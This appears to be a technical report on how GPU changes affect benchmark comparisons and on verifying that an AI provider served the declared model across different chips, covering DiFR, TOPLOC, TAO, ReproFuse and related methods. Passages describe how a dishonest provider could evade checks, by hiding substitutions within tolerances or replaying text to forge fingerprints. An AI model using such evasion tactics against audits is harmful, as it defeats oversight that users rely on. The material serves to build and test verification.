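When both programs run on the B200, the agent's code is 10% faster than the expert's. The recorded times, 36 seconds against 75, make the agent's code look more than twice as fast, while the speedups, 3.3 against 4, make the agent look worse than the expert. Running both on the B200 is the fairest of the three comparisons, but it still favours the agent, because the expert's code was optimised for a different chip.

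When the old chips are retired, the evaluator has to time the starting code again, together with any reference solution and the experts' final programs. This takes little work if someone saved the programs. The evaluator can usually keep the correctness checks, but may need to adjust their tolerances for the rounding differences described earlier.

The experts' working sessions are the expensive part. If each training run takes 10 minutes, an expert can do at most 48 runs, one after another, in an eight-hour session. A new chip that halves that time allows 96, and the expert might find a better solution. The agent may gain more from the faster chip than the expert, because a person spends much of the session reading and thinking. Timing the old programs again cannot correct for this. A few new expert sessions on the new chip would at least show whether the old results are still a reasonable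 guide.

### What each remedy loses

An evaluator can set the budget in tokens, a unit that doesn't depend on the chip's speed or price. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a limit of one million output tokens per attempt for its benchmark of open mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. But some models use many more tokens than others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a limit equal to Opus 5's total would have stopped Sonnet 5 less than a third of the way through. A token limit also doesn't count the time that tools take, and it counts a token from a small model the same as one from a large model, which needs far more computation.

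A budget in arithmetic operations corrects for the size of the model. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter, which is a number the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, though models that use only some of their parameters for each token need fewer. Outside evaluators often can't apply this rule because companies keep the size of their models secret. A plain count also gives an FP4 operation the same weight as a BF16 one, though FP4 operations are faster.

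The time limit can also be long enough that it rarely affects scores. Terminal-Bench chose the resources for version 4.0 by running the tasks with more than they needed and then picking settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. A faster chip should therefore hardly change their scores, but it could help Sonnet 5, which still sometimes ran out of time. Long limits also make the test more expensive, and the score no longer reflects how quickly a model finds a solution. Terminal-Bench treats a change in resources as a reason to rerun all the models, because it can affect results.

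A laboratory can keep a few of the old chips as a reference machine for running-time scores. New results then remain comparable with old ones as long as the machine works and its software does not change. However, the test becomes less relevant each year. Tests on an L40S cannot measure whether a model can write good kernels for the B200's new instructions, and NVFP4 kernels would not run on it as intended. A model might also score worse on the old chip because its training data contains more code for newer ones.

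Remeasuring the baseline on each new chip keeps the test relevant. PyTorch runs on many kinds of hardware, so Ouyang and colleagues expect evaluators to repeat KernelBench whenever a new platform appears. But a speedup of 2 on an A100 and a speedup of 2 on a B200 are measured against different baselines, so a trend over several years would combine progress in models with changes in PyTorch and the chips. To separate the effect of these changes from progress in models, the laboratory can run some of the same models on both chips before it retires the old ones. If changing the chip alone lowers a model's score from 47% to 36%, a newer model's 45% on the new chip is an improvement, even though it is below the old record.

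## How can outputs be checked on a different chip, and what happens to the tolerances?

Suppose a provider runs a model on H200s, while the auditor who checks its work has only A100s. The auditor reruns some of the logged prompts and finds small differences from the logged answers. Rounding may explain all of them. But a cheaper model, a coarser number format or a fault in the provider's software would also cause differences, so the auditor has to decide whether one of these contributed.

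An auditor who checks outputs on a different type of chip has to allow a tolerance rather than require an exact match, unless the provider uses kernels that produce identical results on both chips. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service with special kernels that produce the same bits on every run. Its outputs always matched between GPUs of the same type, even in different machines, but never between an A100 and an H100.

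Comparing whole texts does not help, because they diverge after one early flip. Verifiers avoid this by replaying the provider's text. They give the model the prompt and the complete answer, and the model computes which token it would have written at each position. A flip at token 50 then counts as one mismatch, because the model still uses the provider's text to compute token 51. Replay is also faster than generation because the model can process all positions together. *DiFR* puts its throughput at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

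### How DiFR scores an answer

DiFR (divergence from reference) has one version for tokens and one for activations, the internal numbers a model computes before its logits. The token version, Token-DiFR, uses the Gumbel-max sampling described earlier, which picks the token with the highest sum of logit and random number.

1. The provider reveals the prompt, the answer, the random seed and the sampling settings. The verifier also needs the model's weights and the provider's sampling procedure.
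2. The verifier replays the answer and computes its own logits, ℓ, at every position.
3. It regenerates the random numbers, r, from the seed and computes z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × r(i) for every token i, where T is the temperature.
4. The score at each position is the highest z minus the z of the token that the provider wrote. If the two sides chose the same token, the score is zero.
5. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores over a batch of tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold.

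For example, suppose the verifier's two highest totals are 20.50 and 20.45, and the provider wrote the token with 20.45. The score is 0.05, which a change of chip could easily cause. If the provider wrote a token with a total of 17.50, the score is 3, which is hard to explain by rounding. Honest runs occasionally produce such scores too, so the verifier judges the average score rather than the score of a single token.

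Activation-DiFR compares the activations directly. Models of the size tested have thousands of activations per token, so the provider multiplies them by a random matrix to compress them into an activation fingerprint of a few numbers, such as eight. The verifier applies the same matrix to its own activations, and the score is the distance between the two fingerprints. Multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves distances, so large differences in the activations remain visible.

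The activation version needs no shared sampling seed and can detect a changed model even where both sides produce the same token, but it does not show how the provider chose the text. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, then replay it once through the declared model to obtain valid fingerprints. This would still require running the declared model, but replaying the text takes less compute than generating it.

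### Calibration and detection rates

To set the threshold, the verifier runs the declared model on machines it trusts and scores those answers in the same way. It then chooses a threshold that only a small share of honest batches exceed. The DiFR experiments used half of the tokens for calibration and the other half for testing. A well-chosen cap could cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of more than five.

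The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. The verifier ran the inference engine vLLM in BF16 on an H200. The honest runs also included an H200 with Hugging Face's software, A100s, and groups of four chips that shared the work. The experiments did not include a Blackwell chip, so the results are not direct evidence about a move to the B200.

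The table gives the token results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. AUC is the probability that a batch from a changed set-up scores higher than an honest one. The last column gives the same measure but covers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For both measures, 0.5 is no better than guessing. "FP8 cache" means the software stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in FP8.

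| Change | Tokens per batch | AUC | AUC below 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.9993 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 cache | 1,000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| FP8 cache | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| FP8 cache | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

A verifier who wants few false alarms therefore needs closer to 1,000 tokens than 300 to detect 4-bit weights reliably. Activation fingerprints separated 4-bit weights perfectly with only four tokens, and with 16 they reached 0.998 for the FP8 cache at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

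Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for making accusations, since 10,000 checks of honest work would produce 100 false alarms. The experiment also has too little data to establish a much lower rate for the largest batches. Most honest set-ups for this model supplied roughly 630,000 tokens each, and the half used for testing fills only about 30 separate batches of 10,000 tokens.

In a small audit of public services, DiFR sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B. It used greedy decoding, which needs no shared seed. The score for Groq, which designs its own chips, fell between the scores for DiFR's own BF16 and FP8-cache runs, consistent with the near-BF16 service that Groq advertised. Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher, but both used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference,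 and the verifier still has to find out what. A dishonest provider could also pass such an audit by running the declared model only for greedy requests.

### TOPLOC's fingerprint

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses the activations differently. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes one set of activations from the model's last hidden layer and keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest. It keeps the largest because rounding disturbs them less than small ones, which often result from two nearly equal numbers cancelling. The provider then stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 for a list of the positions and values.

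The verifier replays the text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. It counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent and, for the others, measures how far apart the fraction bits are. An answer in BF16 passes if at most 38 exponents differ and the fraction differences have a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8.

The worst honest case between a single A100 and a single RTX 4090 had 18 different exponents and a mean fraction difference of 6.30. The worst figures between chips of the same type were 20 and 5.06, so changing the chip added little. By contrast, using a different model changed at least 125 exponents, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt changed at least 67.

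This was a mild test of a chip change. The RTX 4090 belongs to the Ada generation, whose 16-bit matrix arithmetic matches the A100's, so differences in kernels probably caused most of the deviation. Ong and colleagues also chose their limits after looking at these results, so the absence of false alarms is not independent evidence. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which describes a check on training runs, by contrast gives a false-alarm estimate only for a run not used for calibration, and notes that even this estimate does not predict future runs.

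Small changes are harder for TOPLOC to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between FP8 and BF16, and expect that a verifier may need the same chip set-up and attention kernel to tell them apart reliably. The DiFR experiments measured the effect of a mismatch on both kinds of fingerprint. The table shows how many bytes per token each fingerprint needed to detect an FP8 cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.999 at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

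| Chips | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and verifier both on H200s | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Provider on A100s, verifier on H200s | 7.25 | 32 |

### How a new chip breaks the threshold

A hypothetical example illustrates how a chip change affects false alarms. On the old chip, scores for honest batches are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 3.09 gives 0.1% false alarms. A substitute model's scores have a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation. The provider then moves to a new chip, which raises the honest mean to 1.

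| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Substitute detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 3.09 | 0.1% | 97% |
| New chip, old threshold | 3.09 | 1.8% | 97% |
| New chip, new threshold | 4.09 | 0.1% | 82% |

In 10,000 checks of honest work, false alarms rise from 10 to about 180. The higher threshold brings false alarms back to 10, but 18% of the substitute's batches then pass instead of 3%.

The last row assumes that the substitute still scores 5. If the new chip raises its score to 6, the higher threshold detects it 97% of the time, as before. Detection therefore falls when a provider claims the allowance for the new chip but runs the substitute on old ones.

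The verifier should recalibrate its threshold for the new chip before collecting more data, because more data raises the false-alarm rate of a threshold set on the old chip. If the verifier averages 25 independent batches, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.2, and a threshold of 0.62 gives 0.1% false alarms on the old chip. On the new chip, the average for honest outputs centers on 1 and exceeds that threshold 97% of the time. Recalibrating the threshold to 1.62 brings the false-alarm rate back to 0.1%, and the verifier still detects the substitute almost every time.

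In the DiFR measurements of Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs had a mean score of 0.00 on an H200 and 0.02 on an A100. An H200 with an FP8 cache also scored 0.02, to two decimals. If a verifier averaged 10,000 uncapped scores and set the threshold at 0.01, it would accept honest work from the H200 and reject nearly every honest batch from the A100.

The chip alone does not explain this result, because four A100s sharing the work had a mean of 0.00, and so did a single A100 with either of the smaller models. Software made a larger difference. Hugging Face's implementation on an H200 scored 0.06, above the 0.05 for a model with 4-bit weights.

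### One threshold per chip or one for all?

A verifier can keep a separate threshold for each declared chip. This keeps the tolerance narrow, but the verifier needs trusted runs from every permitted combination of chip and software. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), for example, derives a fault-detection threshold from a single Tesla T4. All 44 operations checked on that chip gave the same bits on every repeat, but the paper warns against assuming this for other hardware. The verifier also needs some way to confirm which chip the provider used, because a provider could declare the chip with the widest tolerance and run a substitute on another.

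Alternatively, a single tolerance can cover all permitted chips, which lets the provider mix them freely. The tolerance then has to be wide enough for the noisiest permitted set-up. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding more set-ups to the honest baseline made small changes undetectable with the average token score.

| Honest baseline | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 with vLLM | detected | detected | detected |
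| H200s and A100s with vLLM | detected | detected | missed |
| The same, plus Hugging Face | detected | hard to detect | missed |

In the second row, the FP8 cache could still be detected even though its mean score without capping equalled that of the honest single A100. The A100 differed from the verifier on fewer tokens, about 3% compared with 4% for the FP8 cache, but its largest scores were higher. Capping those scores probably lowered the A100's average enough to separate the two.

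DiFR suggests a way to set the tolerance without testing every chip. The verifier makes a small deliberate change on its own machine, such as switching to an FP8 cache, and accepts any deviation up to the size that this change causes. This is simple, but a provider that makes the same change will pass.

Some changes cannot be detected across different chips, whichever option the verifier chooses. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) compares the differences caused by several changes with the background noise between an A100 and an H100. The difference between two 4-bit formats was 21 to 27 times the noise, and the difference between attention kernels was 5 to 10.5 times. Changing the batch size or the number of chips sharing the work produced differences no larger than the noise. Most customers would not mind, since these changes do not alter the model,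 but a verifier cannot use this method to learn how the provider organised the computation.

### Can a provider cheat inside the tolerance?

Badash and colleagues objected that a provider could hide a deliberate change within the tolerance. This is possible when the check uses an average score. With a threshold of 0.01 and a batch of 10,000 tokens, the scores can add up to 100, so a provider whose other tokens all match could replace 100 tokens with alternatives that each trail by 1 nat and still pass.

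*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that BF16 rounding differences between machines left a gap that attackers could exploit. Using FP32 reduced the differences by three to four orders of magnitude, but the provider loses the speed of BF16.

Checks can also perform well in testing and still miss some kinds of fault. In 8,232 test cases, the checks in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) raised no false alarms and detected everything the researchers expected them to. But four of the five kinds of fault in the last stage of the kernel escaped every check, even when the fault corrupted every output number.

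The verifier can respond by leaving the provider less freedom and checking repeatedly. A simpler test than Token-DiFR measures how improbable the provider's tokens are on average and ignores the seed. DiFR shows that running a 4-bit model at a slightly lower temperature, chosen so that the average matches, defeats this test. Token-DiFR still detects the model because the seed determines nearly every token. DiFR also simulates a fault that picks one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. The average score missed this fault for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme 0.01% of tokens perfectly separated faulty from correct outputs with 10,000 tokens. A verifier can compute several such scores from the same replay.

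The provider must also be unable to predict which answers the verifier will check. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training, derives its random selection from results to which the provider has already committed. If a provider substitutes a model for a share c of its answers, and each check detects a substitute with probability d, then n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − cd)ⁿ

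With c = 1%, d = 82% and n = 300, this is 91%. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, an honest provider would also trigger at least one alarm in 26% of such audits. A single alarm is therefore a reason to check more answers, preferably on the provider's type of chip.

Repeated checks can reveal even a small persistent shift if the verifier knows the honest average. When a single tolerance covers several chips, the verifier knows only a range for that average, and more samples do not narrow it, so a provider that stays within the range can go undetected indefinitely.

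The other approach is to measure the tolerance more carefully. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) replaced hand-picked tolerances with ones measured on correct kernels, which were typically about 200 times tighter. Detection of faulty kernels rose from 73% to 82%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 1.1%.

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to every operation in a model. They ran 50 inputs on an A100, an H100, an RTX 6000 and an RTX 4090. For each operation, they recorded the largest differences between any two chips and multiplied them by three, as a safety margin, to set the tolerance. If someone disputes an answer, the two sides narrow the disagreement to a single operation and test it against its tolerance.

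Yao and colleagues then attacked their own system by altering the intermediate results as much as the tolerances allowed, trying to make the model choose a particular wrong token or label. They made 1,250 attempts on each of three models, and none succeeded. When they replaced the measured tolerances with a theoretical bound on rounding error, up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. With a worst-case bound, which has to be wider, up to 12.6% succeeded. The measured tolerances raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

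These attacks targeted randomly chosen tokens, which trailed the model's first choice by around 20 nats on average for Qwen3-8B. With the threefold margin, the failed attacks closed about 2 nats of that gap. At the near-ties described earlier, a provider would have a much smaller gap to close to switch to the second-best token. TAO therefore gives good evidence that a provider cannot force an arbitrary answer, but much weaker evidence that it cannot choose between two nearly tied ones.

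The results also apply only to FP32. The theoretical bounds assume IEEE 754 rounding rules, which the 16-bit matrix units do not follow. Yao and colleagues did not measure tolerances for BF16, where outputs differ far more between chips even without cheating.

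## Can different chips be made to agree exactly, and at what cost?

If the provider's chip and the auditor's chip produced the same bits, the auditor would need no tolerance, and a dishonest provider would have none to exploit. Software can already make one type of chip repeat its own results exactly. Making different types agree is harder because their matrix units add numbers in different ways.

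### Exact repeats on one type of chip

Thinking Machines' 2025 article on the effect of batch size also offers kernels that remedy it by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size. The inference engines vLLM and SGLang now have modes that use such kernels.

These kernels fix the order in which a chip adds blocks of products, but not the arithmetic inside the matrix unit. The A100 and the H100 do that arithmetic differently, so the same kernel can give different bits on the two chips.

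Thinking Machines reported that its kernels slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger slowdown. For one multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA's library reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-independent kernel reached 194 trillion, or 63% less. That kernel doesn't split long sums between cores or use some of the chip's newer features.

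The slower kernels also affect customers who don't need exact repeats. In one test, a server handled ten ordinary requests at 845 tokens per second in total. An eleventh ordinary request raised the total to 931. When the eleventh request instead required exact repeats, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to about 415.

LLM-42 avoids this by checking the text after the fast kernels have written it.

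1. The engine writes tokens as usual, with whatever batch size the traffic produces.
2. It replays a window of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, for which the kernels always add in the same order.
3. It releases the tokens that match the replay. At the first mismatch, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

With LLM-42, more than half of the requests finished without a rollback. But the replay uses the chip's own matrix units, so an A100 and an H100 would each consistently produce its own version of the text. Cooper and colleagues note that LLM-42 gives repeatable output only within one GPU architecture.

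Even on one chip, other things vary besides batch size. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on an H200. They varied the batch and how the engine divided long prompts and reused cached results, then compared every bit of the logits. With Llama 3.1 8B, the logits matched in all 784 comparisons under vLLM's mode. With Gemma 3 4B, they matched in only 209 of 784 under one vLLM configuration. One cause was an attention kernel whose settings depended on the longest text in the batch.

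Qin and colleagues then built Vosti, an inference engine with a formal proof that its output is repeatable. The proof shows that the engine gives each kernel the correct inputs, however it schedules the requests, and that each kernel performs the same operations on those inputs in the same order. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-independent modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

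The proof assumes a fixed configuration, which includes the model weights, the number formats and the hardware platform. Qin and colleagues state that it does not establish agreement between platforms. If a laboratory moved Vosti from H200s to B200s, the proof could support repeatability on each chip but would not show that the two chips produce the same output. The proof also doesn't show that the output is correct, since an engine that always returned zeros would be repeatable too.

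The EigenAI verification service requires the provider and the verifiers to use the same GPU model. Each request specifies the chip architecture, the driver and the exact software package. *EigenAI* reports that its kernels keep 95 to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's library on Hopper chips, so exact repeats on one type of chip need not be slow. But a provider that replaces its H100s also needs verifiers with the new chip, and somebody has to keep some H100s to check the old answers.

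### Calculating in FP32

The FP32 results described earlier come from LayerCast, Yuan and colleagues' method. It stores a model's weights in BF16. For each linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, LayerCast makes a temporary FP32 copy of that matrix and passes the copy to NVIDIA's library.

In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it left at most 0.51% of problems with different text. Yuan and colleagues had reported less than 3.4% in tests that also varied the number of chips and the batch size.

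The underlying bits seldom match, because the library still selects different kernels for different chips. The gap between the two highest logits was identical at only 4.0% of positions on the A100 and L40S, and at 2.3% when one of the chips was an H100. LayerCast therefore suits someone who wants the same text nearly every time, but not a verifier who compares hashes of logits. Even a difference in the text would not prove cheating, because if 0.2% of honest answers differ, a check of 1,000 honest answers would find about two mismatches.

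LayerCast also slows text generation because the chip has to make an FP32 copy of a layer's weights each time it uses that layer. The copy takes four bytes per weight instead of two, and a chip spends much of its time during generation reading weights from memory.

### Fixing the order of every addition

Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse also calculates in FP32 but replaces the library's kernels for the linear layers. Each FP32 operation on a chip's ordinary cores follows IEEE 754, so two chips that perform the same sequence of operations on the same inputs must get the same bits. ReproFuse follows four rules to keep the sequence the same.

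1. The kernels do all their arithmetic on the ordinary cores and never use the matrix units.
2. The shapes of the matrices determine the kernel settings, with no autotuning, so every chip uses the same settings.
3. The kernel divides a long sum into consecutive segments, whose number depends only on the length of the sum. A second kernel adds the segment totals from first to last.
4. For batches of up to 64 requests, the order of addition does not depend on the batch size.

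The third rule matters because some fast kernels let each core add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on small differences in timing. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a kernel 50 times on the same chip, it gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 combinations of chip and matrix shape. Adding the segments in a fixed order always gave the same result and was about 4% faster at the median. A kernel that didn't split the sums would also repeat exactly, but it was 1.9 to 5.6 times slower for five of the six shapes.

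Giving up autotuning usually caused only a small slowdown. On shapes that the tested models use, the fixed settings were 1.4% slower than the best settings at the median and 21.9% slower in the worst case.

Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with the same input bits, and every output bit matched. They then ran the three models and four benchmarks described earlier. The three chips produced identical text in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other, the text for one mathematics problem differed because of the flip traced earlier to the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace.

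Attention and the other remaining kernels also prevent the logits from matching exactly. Between the A100 and L40S, the gap between the top two logits was identical at 98.4% of positions. In comparisons with the H100, it was identical at 9.6%, although the median difference was 0.0000079 nats. The earlier flip formula implies that a difference of this size would change roughly one token in 2.5 million. ReproFuse gives the same bits in the linear layers and almost always the same text, but a check that hashes the logits would still fail.

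ReproFuse reads the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 inside the cores, so it avoids LayerCast's large temporary copies. It ran 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S.

Cooper and colleagues plot ReproFuse's running times beside those of ordinary BF16 but do not state the ratio. Their timings give an upper limit on it for individual layers. One layer of Llama-3.2-3B has a matrix of 16,384 by 3,072 weights, which takes up 101 megabytes in BF16. Any BF16 kernel has to read these weights, which takes at least 50 microseconds on the H100 and 117 on the L40S. With a batch of 32 requests, ReproFuse took 205 microseconds on the H100 and 191 on the L40S. For this layer and batch size, it therefore takes at most 4.1 times as long as an ordinary BF16 kernel on the H100 and 1.6 times as long on the L40S.

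Avoiding the matrix units can slow a model more when it reads a long prompt than when it generates text, because the chip processes many of the prompt's tokens at once and could otherwise use those units more fully. The A100's ordinary cores perform at most 19.5 trillion FP32 operations per second, one sixteenth of what its matrix units can do in BF16. In direct tests, multiplications that avoided the matrix units were a median of 2.4 times slower than TF32 during generation and 5.6 times slower for long prompts. The matrix units are faster in BF16 than in TF32, so the slowdown relative to BF16 may be greater.

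A newer chip may also be no faster under these rules. The L40S ran faster than the H100 on four of five layers, partly because it has more FP32 capacity outside its matrix units. A laboratory that bought new chips for their matrix units would gain nothing from those units in these calculations.

ReproFuse does not reproduce results recorded earlier in BF16, because it uses different arithmetic. A lab that wants an exact reference for its old models has to run them with ReproFuse, either on the old chips while it still has them or later on any chip that passes the same bit tests.

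### RepOps and the settling of disputes

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle in a library called RepOps. Each number in a matrix product is a separate sum. RepOps computes many of these sums in parallel but adds the terms within each sum one after another. It also replaces functions such as exponentials and hyperbolic tangents, whose results can vary between platforms.

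RepOps covers every operation in DistilBERT, a small language model, and in the Llama family, including attention, which ReproFuse leaves out. But the evidence that it gives the same bits on different chips is weaker. Arun and colleagues timed RepOps on T4, RTX 3090 and A100 chips but did not publish a bit-by-bit comparison between them. They do offer a demonstration of some Llama models on an ordinary processor and a GPU.

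The table shows how much extra time RepOps needed compared with PyTorch, with both calculating in FP32.

| Model and task | Chip | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, inference | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Llama 1B, inference | T4 | 218% |
| Llama 1B, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama 1B, training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama 8B, inference | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| DistilBERT, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |

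An operator who now uses BF16 would also incur the overhead of moving to FP32. Small models slow down more because adding the terms of each sum in sequence leaves many cores idle.

Verde uses RepOps to settle disputes between providers. A client gives the same training job to two of them. If they return different models, a referee compares hashes of their saved checkpoints to find the first training step where they differ. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation where they differ and, if its inputs match, recomputes only that operation. With 20 checkpoints in each round of the search, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training.

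The client gets the correct model if at least one provider is honest, but has to pay for the training twice. Honest providers' results must match exactly, because with ordinary kernels two honest providers with different chips could disagree at the first step, and the referee would wrongly find one of them at fault. TAO, described earlier, narrows a dispute in a similar way but allows a tolerance at the end.

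### Imitating the provider's chip

Hawkeye lets the provider keep its ordinary kernels and leaves the verifier to reproduce their arithmetic. Badash and colleagues use the tests described earlier to work out how a matrix unit groups, truncates and rounds its numbers. Their software then repeats these steps on a CPU.

Such software could reproduce A100 results even when A100s are no longer available, including results produced before anyone planned an audit. LayerCast, ReproFuse and RepOps cannot do this, because the provider has to use them in the original run.

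Badash and colleagues compared the software with real chips on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 by 16 matrices, and every bit matched. The tests covered the Ampere, Ada and Hopper generations and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. The researchers give fewer details about the exact matches with 4,096 by 4,096 matrices mentioned earlier.

One multiplication of that size took 40.6 to 52.5 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, depending on the format and the chip being imitated. An A100 could do it in 0.44 milliseconds at its peak speed, so the imitation is about 100,000 times slower. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, which would take about 6 seconds at this rate. A 1,000-token answer would take more than an hour and a half. Repeating all of GSM8K, with 300 tokens for each of its 1,319 answers, would take about 27 days on one M4 Pro.

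Badash and colleagues reply that an auditor has to reproduce a computation only once and can accept a slow check. That is reasonable for a few selected answers. A GPU version could be faster, but they leave it to future work.

To reproduce a full matrix multiplication, a verifier needs to know about the provider's kernel as well as its GPU, although Badash and colleagues say that knowing the GPU is enough. The GPU is enough to imitate a single matrix-unit instruction. But in FP16, a sum of 4,096 products takes 256 instructions, and the kernel determines whether they run in one sequence or the sum is split into parts. Hawkeye's detailed tests used kernels that its developers had written. To reproduce the output of a commercial library, a verifier would also need to know how that library orders the additions. Attention needs further work of the same kind, and Badash and colleagues have not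 yet built their software into a whole model.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Another approach lets the two chips calculate slightly different values, then rounds them to the same number. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) develops this approach for training. The provider and the verifier both calculate in FP64 and round the result of each layer to FP32. The chips' FP64 results differ very little, so rounding usually removes the difference, but it fails when a value lies almost halfway between two FP32 numbers.

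Suppose a provider and a verifier each round their chip's result to a whole number. The provider's chip calculates 2.4999 and the verifier's 2.5001, so the provider gets 2 and the verifier would get 3. If the provider records that it rounded down, the verifier can do the same and also get 2.

The verifier must not copy every rounding decision, though. If the provider calculates 3.0001 and the verifier 2.9999, both should round to 3, but a verifier who copied the provider's decision to round down would get 2. The provider therefore records "ignore" when its value is close to a number that the shorter format can represent.

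Srivastava and colleagues tested this method on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Every pair of chips produced identical weights when the recorded rounding decisions were used. The weights diverged when the chips calculated in FP64 and rounded without those decisions.

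The main overhead is storage. Each decision has three possible values, so five of them fit into one byte. After compression, the log took 96 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 for GPT-2. Training ResNet-50 took about 78,000 steps (100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 64), so a full log would take about 7.5 terabytes. The prototype increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 for the verifier. Srivastava and colleagues also list as a limitation that training in a longer format is slow.

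The verifier leaves nearly all of the log unused. For GPT-2, it had to correct only about 21 of some 92 million decisions per step. If the provider could predict which values would lead to corrections, it could keep a far smaller log, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably.

A dishonest provider that knows the verifier's chip could choose which way each of these close decisions goes. With 21 of them in a single step, it could choose among about two million combinations. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the provider little power, because each choice only changes how a number is rounded and the provider still has to use the agreed data and settings. They found that the order of the training data affected the model far more than the choice of chip, but they have not ruled out harmful combinations.

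Arun and colleagues object instead that the method works only if the difference between the chips stays within the extra bits of the longer format, and that this is not guaranteed for every calculation.

### Comparing the methods

The table starts with the methods for one type of chip. "Same bits" refers to the part of the calculation that the method covers.

| Method | What agrees | Chips tested | Slowdown or other cost | What the provider has to do |
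|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-independent kernels | same bits for some models and settings | one type at a time | multiplications 20 to 63% slower | use special kernels |
| LLM-42 | same text | one type at a time | depends on the share of requests that need exact repeats | replay text before releasing it |
| EigenAI | same bits | H100 | 2 to 5% slower kernels | fix the chip, driver and software |
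| Vosti | same bits | H200 | slower than ordinary engines | use the Vosti engine |
| LayerCast | nearly always the same text | A100, L40S, H100 | twice the bytes per weight, plus copying | calculate in FP32 |
| ReproFuse | same bits in linear layers, nearly always the same text | A100, L40S, H100 | up to 4.1 times slower than BF16 for one H100 layer | use fixed FP32 kernels |
| RepOps | same bits by design | T4, RTX 3090, A100 (speed only) | 58 to 218% more time than FP32 for Llama inference | use fixed FP32 operations |
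| Hawkeye | same bits in matrix products | Ampere, Ada and Hopper chips | none for the provider, about 50 seconds per large product for the verifier | declare the chip and the order of additions |
| Recorded rounding | same bits in trained weights | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, 20 to 96 MB per step | train in FP64 and keep the log |

A provider that wants to keep its BF16 speed can use Hawkeye's slow check or a verifier with the same type of chip. ReproFuse is better for a laboratory that controls its own evaluations and can accept slower runs. Recorded rounding suits training runs for which the provider agrees in advance to an audit.

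### Agreement on newer and larger systems

None of the methods for making different chip types agree has a published bit-for-bit test on a Blackwell chip such as the B200. ReproFuse should work on the B200 if the chip's ordinary cores follow IEEE 754 and the compiler preserves the order of operations. Imitating the B200's matrix unit also seems feasible, because Khattak and Mikaitis have already built a software model of it.

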